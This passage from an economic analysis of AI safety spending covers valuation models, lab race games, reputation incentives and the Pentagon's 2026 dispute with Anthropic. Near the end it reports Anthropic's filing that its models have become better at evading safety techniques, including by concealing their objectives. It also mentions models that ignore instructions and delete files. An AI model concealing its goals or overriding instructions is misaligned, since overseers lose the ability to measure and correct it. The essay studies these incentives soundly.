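The lab example assumed that $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000. At the rate in Jones's baseline, the same money buys a cut of about 1 in 9 million, which is about 900 times smaller. That cut would be worth only $380 million to Americans. Society's break-even point, 1 in 3.4 million, lies between the two. Neither assumption comes from data. Jones let ξ vary between 0 and 0.99 in his simulations, which suggests he was very uncertain about its value.

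His curve may also be a poor guide to small budgets. He extrapolates down from the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, so on his curve the first billion dollars has hardly more effect than the hundredth billion. If a field has a few good, cheap ideas that are still unfunded, the first billion could do far more than the curve implies.

Other modellers assume that safety work is much more effective. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator moving computing power from a lab's customers to safety research during an 18-month sprint to very advanced AI. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Gan says these numbers describe a scenario based on judgments about risk and are not estimates.

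All these models assume that more safety spending makes the world safer. One commenter in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online discussion of Jones's paper, doubted this. Many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse, and the commenter feared that spending $100 billion a year could do net harm. If it did, Δp would be negative, and society would be better off without the project however many lives were at stake.

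### Do values from small risks apply to extinction?

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from studies of risks around 1 in 10,000. Hammitt, in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, warns against applying them to much larger risks. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk cannot pay $10 million to avoid certain death, so the amount paid per unit of risk must fall at some point as the risk grows. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* adjusts the value downward for this reason. In its Covid scenarios, the yearly risk of death could change by nearly 1 percentage point, several orders of magnitude more than in ordinary federal rule-making.

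The objection barely affects the lab example. A project that cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1,000 to each American, and the studies observe trades of that kind. The $3.4 quadrillion is only a step in the calculation, and nobody would have to pay it. Jones's 1% is a hundred times larger, so it is more exposed to the objection. His model partly accounts for the problem, because people in it mind each further sacrifice more as their consumption shrinks.

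The ordinary value of a statistical life may also be too low for deaths in a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley note that British and American agencies have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die, and suggest that the same reasoning applies to nuclear winter or an engineered plague. People presumably also care whether their children and everyone they know die with them, which the extra wages paid for dangerous work don't measure. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, used the value of a statistical life and found that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

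### If nobody knows the risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most thorough case against this kind of calculation in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

Nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened, so its risk can't be estimated from past cases, as an insurer estimates the risk of a car crash. There is also no theory of how AI and its governance will develop that compares with what astronomers use to estimate the risk from large asteroids, where they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and they vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put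 the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero.

Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good except that one never gives a probability below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. It would take around 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart under a common scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or take up forecasting.

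These disagreements are large enough to change the result of Jones's model. Spread evenly over the decades to 2100, the experts' 3% is about 0.4% a decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05%. With his other baseline settings, the published equation gives optimal spending of more than 5% of GDP at the experts' risk and zero at the superforecasters'. After the correction for units, it gives zero for both. The comparison is rough because Jones's model requires the risk if nobody tried to reduce it, and the forecasters presumably expected people to do something. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that this do-nothing risk isn't well defined, since companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product.

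Jones has also drawn criticism from within economics, where *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like his takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans.

Another reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restricting AI would make matters worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. The tournament is also four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Shulman and Thornley note that in 2022, performance on two of four benchmarks was already outside the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely a year earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the broader view behind Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism, including the idea that people can control advanced AI without aligning it.

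If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Jones's percentages of GDP have no foundation, and neither does any claim about exactly how far current spending falls short. The 3,400-fold gap remains, because the probability cancels out of it, but no one can use it to judge which projects are worth their cost.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) nonetheless leaves a good deal of room for research. It calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further study could show whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the question. Research that answers such a question can be valuable even to people who expect good news. For example, a hypothetical $500 billion safeguard might cut the risk by 1 percentage point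 if the danger is real, which would be worth $34 trillion to Americans. If there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, the safeguard is worth $340 billion on average, less than it costs. But a $1 billion study that settled the matter would let the country buy the safeguard only if it was needed. The study would pay for itself as long as the chance of bad news was above about 1 in 33,500. A sceptic could fairly reply that applying this threshold still requires estimating a probability, and that few studies settle anything.

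Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more research on AI's risks, but they think the field concentrates too much on what models could do and has learned very little about how criminals and other attackers actually use them. They also think that spending money needs less justification than restricting what people may build, because a democratic state shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

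In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI creates real risks of misuse and urged governments to invest in resilience. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and finding security holes in hospitals and power grids before attackers do. These measures would help whether or not AI ever threatens extinction. They also protect people who pay nothing for them, so they too are worth more to society than to whoever funds them. Labs fund some of this work, for example through OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider important but insufficient.

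## Does competition between labs make the shortfall worse?

A lab without competitors would still do too little safety research, because most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Competition further discourages safety research, because a rival may get ahead while a lab spends time and computing power on it.

Suppose two labs are racing to build a very advanced AI. It will be worth $1 trillion to the lab that gets there first and nothing to the other. If both develop it carefully, the risk of a catastrophe is 10%, and otherwise each lab has an even chance of winning. If one lab cuts safety work to go faster, its chance of winning rises to 80%, but the risk rises to 20%. If both cut safety, the odds are even again and the risk is 30%. A catastrophe leaves both labs with nothing. On average, they can expect:

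| | Lab B is careful | Lab B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A: $450 billion, B: $450 billion | A: $160 billion, B: $640 billion |
| Lab A cuts safety | A: $640 billion, B: $160 billion | A: $350 billion, B: $350 billion |

Lab A does better by cutting safety whatever Lab B does, because it expects $640 billion instead of $450 billion if Lab B doesn't cut safety, and $350 billion instead of $160 billion if Lab B does. The same is true for Lab B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both labs therefore cut safety and expect $350 billion each, although each could have expected $450 billion if neither had cut it.

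A binding agreement to be careful would solve the labs' own problem, but the public would still get too little safety work. Like labs that pool their research, labs bound by the agreement would turn down any safety work that cost more than it was worth to them jointly, however much it was worth to everyone else.

Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each developer chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. Economists have since asked how the outcome depends on the number of labs, the size of the catastrophe and what the labs know about each other.

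### The number of labs

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its own to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

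The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, a firm expects a net loss even if it wins the race, but it still races. This can be rational. Suppose that safe AGI would be worth $1 trillion to the winner, that a catastrophe would cost each firm's owners $3 trillion (counting their own lives), and that the risk of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. The winner's expected loss is $600 billion, but the owners of a firm that comes second have an expected loss of $1.2 trillion, because they face the same risk with no chance of the $1 trillion gain. They would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, they want to be first.

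Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that competitive pressure may explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds every firm lets each one be more careful without falling behind.

In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, so restricting access to computing power could backfire. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A firm that credibly commits to caution or a public AI project that puts safety first can also lead rivals to slow down.

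However, fewer competitors might mean less effort on everyday safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fiercely competing labs should invest a good deal in preventing many kinds of accident, because that work also improves their products. It finds neglect mainly in research on catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading labs have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

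### Why a bigger catastrophe may not slow the race

In the AGI example, winning is better than losing by $600 billion. If a catastrophe cost each firm's owners $30 trillion instead of $3 trillion, both outcomes would be far worse, but the difference between them would still be $600 billion. David Tan builds a theory on this fact in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He has two countries in mind, the United States and China, but the reasoning carries over to labs in the same position. His two players compare these payoffs:

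deploying first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is what the AI is worth if it is safe, π is the probability that it is safe, and S is the share of its value that goes to the player who comes second. D is each player's loss in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deploying. The term containing D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than

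I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose that the AI has a 60% chance of being safe, deploying it costs $100 billion, and the player who comes second gets nothing. Each player will then want to deploy first if the AI is worth more than about $167 billion. But if the loss from a catastrophe (D) is $3 trillion, the player who deploys can expect to gain overall only if the AI is worth more than about $2.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With a D of $30 trillion, it extends to about $20 trillion. A larger D makes deployment more harmful without making the players less willing to deploy.

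The result depends on the strong assumptions that there are two identical players, that the winner takes nearly everything, and that a catastrophe is equally likely and equally costly whoever deploys. Tan also assumes that the rival is already racing, so a player who waits doesn't avoid the danger. Without that assumption, D no longer cancels. For example, if the AI is worth $1 trillion and D is $3 trillion, a player who deploys first expects to lose $700 billion. A player who waits expects to lose $1.2 trillion if the rival is certain to deploy, but only $600 billion if there is a 50% chance that nobody will, and in that case the player would wait.

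D also returns to the calculation if the players think one of them is safer. A lab that believes its own AI is 10 percentage points less likely than its rival's to cause a catastrophe has an extra incentive to hurry, worth a tenth of D. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the faster it races. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and sees the belief behind it in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

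Tan's result is about when to deploy, and it doesn't imply that safety research is worthless to a lab. In his formula, one percentage point of extra safety is worth 1% of V + D to whoever deploys first, or $40 billion in the example. A racing lab therefore has reason to pay for research that doesn't delay its launch. Work that does delay it, such as a long series of tests, is most at risk.

Besides liability, Tan proposes sharing the prize, perhaps through a treaty that redistributes the profits from AGI. With a D of $3 trillion, the runner-up would need 48% of the AI's value for the race to stop being premature by Tan's standard, and a worse catastrophe would push that share closer to half.

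### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

Racing labs ignore some of the danger they create, and they also want to win. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two forces. Gan models three labs going through a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. A lab that moves more slowly has more safety knowledge when it reaches each dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

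Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, before a lab will accept it:

1. A month's delay makes future profits worth 0.25% less today. If one rule bound all three labs, they would jointly accept the delay as long as it reduced the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.
2. A lab deciding alone bears only a third of the hazard that its speed creates, because the other two labs bear the rest. It therefore requires a reduction three times as large, 0.75 points. Gan calls the additional 0.50 points the hazard externality.
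3. Delay also makes the lab less likely to win a commercial prize, which is half of the industry's final value. This costs it another 2.5% of what it expects to earn. Since it still bears only a third of the hazard, the contest for the prize adds three times that, or 7.5 points.

The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times what the labs would require under a common rule. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of the forces. (The 37 months follow from his formula for the length of the takeoff.)

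| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs decide alone, but speed doesn't help them win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. The contest's share of this reduction depends on whether Gan removes the contest before or after making the labs count all the hazard they create. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If the labs already count all the hazard, the risk is 33% before he removes the contest, and removing it accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two effects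 multiply each other. A lab that bears a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to winning as one that bears all of it.

The numbers describe an illustrative scenario, not the real risk, as in Gan's study of moving computing power to safety research. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then made the contest just strong enough to produce that result. The 7.5 points are therefore what the other forces did not explain, not a measurement of how badly labs want to win.

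With a starting risk of 25%, the contest's share falls to 69% if Gan removes it first and 20% if he removes it second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger force. If the risk is below about 11.8%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, produces the race he assumed. The median AI researcher in the survey Jones cited put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, although Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

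If the scenario is even roughly right, the public-good problem explains only part of the shortfall. The labs could eliminate most of the risk by pursuing their joint profits, even if they gave no weight to the public. A lab doesn't slow down alone, because it would lose the prize to a rival, and paying it for the wider benefits of its research wouldn't change that.

But Gan's split doesn't measure the whole public-good problem either. His hazard externality covers only the harm that labs do to one another, because the labs' payoffs leave out the public's losses. Under the common rule, a 6% risk remains because the labs would lose more than they gained from further delay. Removing that risk would be worth about $204 trillion to Americans, based on the $3.4 quadrillion used earlier for the loss of every American life.

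### What safety research and restraint achieve in a race

Racing can also cancel part of what safety research achieves. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed. Instead they speed up, because a delay would now remove less danger, and the risk falls only to 66%. If every lab must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk falls to 54%, and the labs move so much of the rest into capability research that none is left for customers. The same safety share combined with a common rule on speed lowers the risk to 4%. A donor who funds better safety methods may therefore reduce the risk by less than if the labs had kept to the same speed.

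If only one of the three labs slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve. Safety audits without a limit on speed, like those in the White House Accord of September 2026, would leave each lab with the same reason to hurry.

Gan finds one other way to reach the coordinated pace, which is for every lab to publish all its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would take account of the full hazard its research created for the group. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and their publications also help foreign rivals.

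### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

Competition can also make companies delay releases. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each choose between releasing an AI now and testing it privately first. Private tests miss some faults, while a release shows everyone whether the AI is safe. The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its product turns out to be safe. But if the two products are built in similar ways, the rival also learns a good deal about its own product from that release, without having to release it. A firm may therefore wait for the other to release first, which is free-riding on information, as in Arrow's account of research.

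The outcome depends on how likely the products are to be unsafe. When the risk is fairly low, both firms may release early even though waiting would bring them higher joint profits. When the risk is higher, too few firms release early because each hopes to learn from the other. When it is higher still, neither releases early, which is also what they would choose if they coordinated. Early release is more likely when the first mover's advantage is large or the products are similar. Sometimes a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the fear of missing out.

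"Too few" here means too few to maximize the firms' joint profits. In the model, if a failure would greatly harm society, it is usually better that no firm releases early, so free-riding can protect the public. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI after one period and prevent further damage. This assumption fits a faulty product better than an AI that has escaped human control.

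### How people behaved in a race game

Most evidence about AI races comes from models like these, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the idea on people. They recruited participants online, had them play in pairs, each as a company developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units of game currency, and tied players split the prize.

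A player who chose Unsafe in every round and then won or tied had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the game, depending on the version. A player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a third of that risk.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and many chose Unsafe even in the 90% version. A separate test of their attitude to risk didn't predict how they would play.

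The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players tended to copy their rivals. If a rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were nearly twice as high, at least when the two were level and the player had chosen Safe in the previous round.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

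The experiment also leaves out shared harm, the feature that matters most for catastrophic risk. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The results suggest that people may respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, but they can't show whether people would race towards a disaster they would share.

### When restraint can last

A race isn't always a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-lab example, suppose cutting safety is more dangerous, and the risk is 50% if one lab does it and 60% if both do. A lab that cuts safety while its rival is careful now expects $400 billion, less than the $450 billion it gets by being careful too. But if its rival is already cutting safety, a lab expects $200 billion by doing the same and only $100 billion by staying careful. It is therefore stable for both labs to be careful or for both to cut safety, and the outcome depends on what each lab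 expects the other to do.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion in 2025. As Tan describes their model, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of going first. The prospect of a worse catastrophe can therefore deter a race in their model but not in Tan's. Their model starts before the race, when each side can still choose whether to join, whereas in Tan's the rival is already racing. The disagreement is about whether a lab that holds back can expect its rival to do the same.

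In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how long such restraint can last. Two firms continually choose how fast to advance AI, while safety research progresses at a steady rate. There is no danger unless AI gets ahead of safety research. If it does, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing AI only as fast as safety research progresses.

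The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain joint pacing.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but unconditional racing cannot.

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The first threshold is the profit growth each firm gives up if both slow down, and the second is the profit growth a firm gives up if it slows down alone.

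In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes restraint easier. With an α of 2, a β of 1 and a constant hazard of 0.4, firms cannot sustain pacing if safety research advances at half their top speed, where the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If it advances at three-quarters of that speed, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing becomes possible. Labs in Gan's model respond to better safety research by speeding up, but in this one it reduces the growth that firms lose by being careful, so a grant for safety research could also help slow a race. Fudenberg and Koh do not ask who would pay for the research, which in their model advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do.

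Restraint is harder to sustain when labs can hide their progress. A lab that keeps its most advanced models internal for a long time can build up a large lead before its rival finds out. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing may last only if labs deploy models soon enough after building them.

Two firms may fail to stop even if both would like to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If firms learn of a rival's decision too slowly, both may keep going until a disaster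 occurs.

Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. In a version of the model where both firms would be better off stopping at once, too little trust makes disaster certain. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help. At moderate levels of trust, if firms learn of each other's actions somewhat faster, each can be tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe again only if they learn faster still.

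## Do customers reward labs for preventing catastrophes?

Customers reward labs for some kinds of safety. A bank that uses a model to answer clients' questions risks its own reputation on the answers. It can't inspect the model as it would a building, so it has to rely on the lab's record. A lab with a good record can charge more, and a scandal over one product can reduce sales of its others. If this pressure extended to catastrophic risk, labs would already have a commercial reason to fund research on preventing catastrophes.

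### How a reputation keeps a seller careful

In 1981 the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out how reputation can keep a seller honest without help from the courts. Buyers pay extra to a seller they trust and stop if the seller lets them down, so cheating puts all of that future income at risk. Suppose a reputation for safety earns a lab an extra $200 million a year, which is worth $2 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. Skipping some tests to save $500 million would then lose the lab money on average if customers had more than a one-in-four chance of finding out.

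Anthropic's executives describe their business in similar terms. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic then found "synergies" between its safety work and models that appeal to companies. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. In an information sheet on safety and security, Anthropic promises that its research teams will keep AI "a reliable and beneficial tool for enterprises".

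On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must submit before it first sells stock to the public. On the cover, the company tells investors that its legal structure is consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It also warns them that a damaged reputation reduces sales. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that a dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

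Sales figures suggest that buyers care more about what the models can do than about whether labs prevent catastrophes. In early March 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $19 billion, after rising 36% in two weeks. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) credits this growth partly to demand for the company's coding models. Anthropic had recently weakened its safety policy by dropping a promise to unilaterally hold back a new model if it didn't yet know how to make it safe. Any customers who left because of that change were too few to stop the growth.

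Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% over the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this mainly to a temporary decline in the quality of its models relative to competitors'. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing. That would be an odd choice if spending on catastrophic risk attracted customers, although companies have other reasons to sound ordinary in a prospectus.

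### Tsoy's model of a lab and its business customers

Labs often sell to companies that build products on their models, and those companies suffer first when a product misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much of the resulting pressure reaches the lab.

In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, while the provider is assumed to lose nothing directly. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add safety training of its own before it competes for travellers. Its cost of serving one traveller, before the fee, is:

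c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's data suit the agency's work less well than the agency's own data do. The parameter b measures how expensive accidents are, β measures how quickly more data reduce them, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model.

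Each agency adds data until the total, k + n^ρ, reaches a target:

(βbA / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

λ is the price of the agency's data, and A is how much its profit rises when its costs fall. Competition makes A larger than it would be if the agencies maximized their joint profits, because an agency with lower costs takes business from the others. In a market of five agencies with moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), A is 2.3 times as large. If β is 1, each agency's target is then about 50% above the level that would maximize joint profits.

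Competition therefore encourages safety here, though it usually discourages safety in the race models. The effect has limits. Tsoy also finds that adding agencies reduces each one's profits, which lowers its target.

The provider's training benefits every agency at once, but the provider earns only what it can bargain for. If it charges a subscription, has half of the bargaining power, and faces a ρ of 0.5, and if the agencies would do some training of their own in any case, it does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would pay for more as a group, but each negotiates alone.

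In this example the agencies make up the difference themselves, so the chatbots end up just as safe but at a higher cost. If the provider does all the training, the chatbots' safety depends on the provider, which may do too much or too little. Tsoy suggests that subsidizing the provider could help. Minimum safety standards would not reduce total safety investment in the model, but very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market.

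Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks from the model. It covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that more training data steadily reduces. Developers already address these errors with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model toward answers that people rate highly. In Tsoy's model, all the money for safety comes from agencies seeking to avoid their own losses, so the provider gains nothing by preventing harm to people outside the market.

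### A frequent fault and a rare disaster

Suppose a lab has 1,000 business customers, and each holds 100,000 conversations a month with its clients through the lab's model. One conversation in 1,000 goes wrong and costs the customer $50. The model also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would kill a million Americans and cost each customer $10 million on average. The lab can halve either the error rate or the chance of the disaster for $20 million a year.

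| | Halving the frequent fault | Halving the risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Change | From 100 bad conversations a month to 50 for each customer | From 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 2,000 |
| Cost to the lab | $20 million a year | $20 million a year |
| Worth to all customers together | $30 million a year | $5 million a year |
| Worth of the lives saved, at $10 million each | None | $5 billion a year |
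| Time before a customer could notice | About a month | Thousands of years |

The lab will fix the frequent fault because customers would pay up to $30 million for the improvement. It has little reason to reduce the risk of disaster, although doing so would be worth 250 times the cost. It can't even collect the $5 million, because a customer that switched to another lab would be just as well protected.

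Customers wouldn't learn from experience which lab was safer. If one lab has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each decade and another has a 0.5% chance, a customer would have to watch a lab for about 6,000 years without a disaster before its record favored the lower risk by 20 to 1.

The lab does have its own business to lose. If that business is worth $20 billion and a disaster would destroy it, halving a 0.1% annual risk of disaster is worth $10 million a year to the owners, half of what the reduction costs. This figure would be the same for a disaster that killed a hundred million people, because the owners can't lose more than the whole business. And if a disaster killed everyone, customers couldn't punish the lab by switching to a more careful competitor.

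Buyers could instead judge labs by their visible conduct, such as whether they let outsiders test their models and publish the results. This may well help, but it rewards a lab for looking careful, and even the developer may not know how safe its model is. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Corporate buyers have far less access to the models, so they are unlikely to judge their safety better than the developer can.

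Customers might also reward catastrophe prevention without meaning to. If the same carelessness causes small and large failures, a lab that loses sales over the small ones will become more careful in general. This is plausible for loss of control, since customers will object to a model that ignores instructions and deletes their files, and that behavior is also a warning sign of loss of control.

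It is much less plausible that customers reward labs for preventing misuse. A model that would help a terrorist make a pathogen can work perfectly well for an accountant. In the filing, Anthropic lists malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure among the ways people could misuse its models. The attacker may be a paying customer, while a hospital whose computers stop working may never have bought anything from the lab. Safeguards can also reduce sales, because a filter strict enough to stop a terrorist will sometimes refuse a biologist.

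In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic wrote far more about risks to investors than about risks to everyone else. The imbalance is normal for a prospectus, which exists to inform investors.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon, a large customer, penalized Anthropic for limiting how it could use Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, based on a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept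 such a term, and Anthropic refused.

In February President Trump said he was directing all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time Hegseth moved against Anthropic. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

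Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, finding that officials wanted to make an example of the company for criticizing them. In the other, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on September 25. The majority accepted that the military might not be able to depend on Claude, because of the limits Anthropic had built into it and because the two sides were still fighting over the contract (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive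 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the court probably would.

Amodei had said that businesses value both trust and reliability. The Pentagon considered a model reliable if it would carry out any lawful task, so Anthropic's restrictions made Claude less reliable in its view. Buyers like the Pentagon will pay for a model that doesn't make mistakes, but they will still resent it if it refuses tasks.

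The Pentagon is not a typical customer, though. Few buyers can blacklist a supplier, and if Judge Lin is right, the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism as well as its contract terms. The dispute also concerned limits on use, and customers might not object to research that doesn't restrict their use. The dispute didn't ruin Anthropic, whose revenue was rising rapidly at the time. But the company now warns investors that its public positions could lead to worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

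### Can the industry police itself?

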